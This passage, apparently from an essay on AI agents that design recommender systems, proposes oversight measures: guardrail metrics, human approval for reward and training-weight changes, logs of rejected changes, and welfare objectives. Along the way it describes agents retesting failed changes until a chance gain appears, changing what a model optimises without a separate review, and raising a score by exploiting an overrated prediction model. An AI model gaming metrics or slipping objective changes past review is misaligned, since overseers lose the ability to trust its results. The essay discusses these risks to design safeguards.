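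Several design agents already work under guardrails, which are limits on secondary metrics. RecEvolve's agents keep a change only if those metrics stay above a threshold, and NetEase's AutoLR has a similar rule, but Kuaishou allows exceptions for large gains. Guardrails influence what an agent builds. After one of the shopping strategies tested by Jiang and colleagues lowered all four guardrail metrics, the agent's next version recovered most of the loss. But those metrics protected sales and watch time, and the descriptions of these deployments mention no welfare measure that can block a launch.

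### Separate approval for changes to the reward

A person who reads a new reward function can catch problems that no metric shows, such as a formula that gives more credit to restless clicking than to a concert someone plays while cooking. The reviewer needs to know what each term measures and which videos would gain or lose most, so a page of examples would help more than the code alone.

This check needs no extra users and little time if it applies only to rewards about to reach a live test. Two of the nine changes that Wang and colleagues report at YouTube were reward changes. Even if dozens more reached live tests, a small group could read them all. Keeping the reviewers independent is harder, because a reviewer whose team has a target for watch time will find it difficult to reject a reward that raises watch time.

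To be workable, the rule would have to require approval for any edit to training labels, the weight of each example or the loss function, not only for edits to code labelled "reward". The largest gain at RecEvolve came when the agents made items with longer watch times count more in training. Pan and colleagues list this among architectural discoveries, but it changes what the model learns to rank highly, just as a new reward would. In the published procedure, software keeps or discards each candidate based on its metrics, with no separate step for changes of this kind.

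YouTube hasn't reported a separate approval either, beyond the engineers' final review of the metrics. Some other companies are stricter and don't let the agent change the objective at all. Meta's search team set the weights in its objective by hand, and Kuaishou's newer agents can't redefine what the model predicts. This is safer, but it also prevents useful corrections, including any that would bring the reward closer to what viewers want.

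### Records of rejected changes

A record of failed ideas shows how many attempts each success took. Without it, an agent can keep testing the same useless change until it shows a gain by chance.

Pan and colleagues kept a history of results, but their agents still sometimes tested ideas that had already failed. Software could prevent most exact repeats by comparing each proposal with the history before a test begins.

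Rejected changes may also be the best evidence of where engagement and welfare conflict. If reviewers turned down twenty changes because they raised complaints along with watch time, the company would learn what kinds of unwelcome changes score well on its metric. An outside auditor could use the same list to check whether the company ever gives up engagement for its users' sake.

Storage costs almost nothing, and several systems already keep most of the data. YouTube's experiment journal includes failures, Alibaba's EvoRec has what Ling and colleagues call a "persistent experiment memory", and *AgentX* reports that Kuaishou's launch-review documents can be traced back to the original proposal. By contrast, the memory that Azhar and colleagues gave Meta's CORAL goes back only nine days. These records exist mainly to help agents find better ideas. An auditor would also need the reasons people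 gave for rejecting a change, and no company has reported letting outsiders see them.

### Giving the agent a welfare metric

All these checks try to stop harmful results while keeping engagement as the agent's objective. A more direct proposal is to make user welfare the objective. The agent would then look for changes that help users, including some no engineer had thought of.

RecEvolve comes closest to a published example. In a live test, its best model raised "user satisfaction" by 3.77%. Pan and colleagues don't define this metric, so it could be a survey score or a measure of behaviour. They introduce the results as "engagement and content metrics" and don't give a confidence interval. The agents chose changes by offline accuracy, so they never worked towards user satisfaction directly.

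An agent working directly from surveys would get very little feedback. Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions", one of the largest ranking changes in its history, raised the share of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5% in a 2018 test. Most ranking changes are much smaller. An agent could instead use predicted survey answers, which are available for every view. But it would then be optimising for the model's predictions, and could raise its score by finding videos that the model overrates.

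Real survey answers can also mislead. Workshop participants noted that people rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, so such a survey barely distinguishes a good evening from a mediocre one. The people who answer may not be typical, and the company chooses the question. Former Facebook employees claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

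A satisfaction score can rise because unhappy users leave. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 users, half of them satisfied. If a new ranking drives away 100 of the dissatisfied before the next survey, satisfaction rises from 50% to 56%, although nobody is better off. The company can avoid this by surveying everyone it assigned to the test, including those who have stopped using the app.

Someone also has to decide what counts as welfare. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding news reduced polarisation, worsened people's reported experience and had no detectable effect on well-being. An agent would keep that change if told to reduce polarisation but discard it if told to improve people's experience.

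These problems make surveys a poor sole objective, but engagement can mislead in the same ways. A sensible design would give the agent predicted survey answers as well as data on users' behaviour. Every few months, people would judge all the agent's launches together using a different survey, perhaps about regret, that the agent couldn't access. If they kept only the launches that did well on this second survey, they would gradually start optimising for it too, so they would have to change the questions from time to time. No company has reported running a design agent this way.
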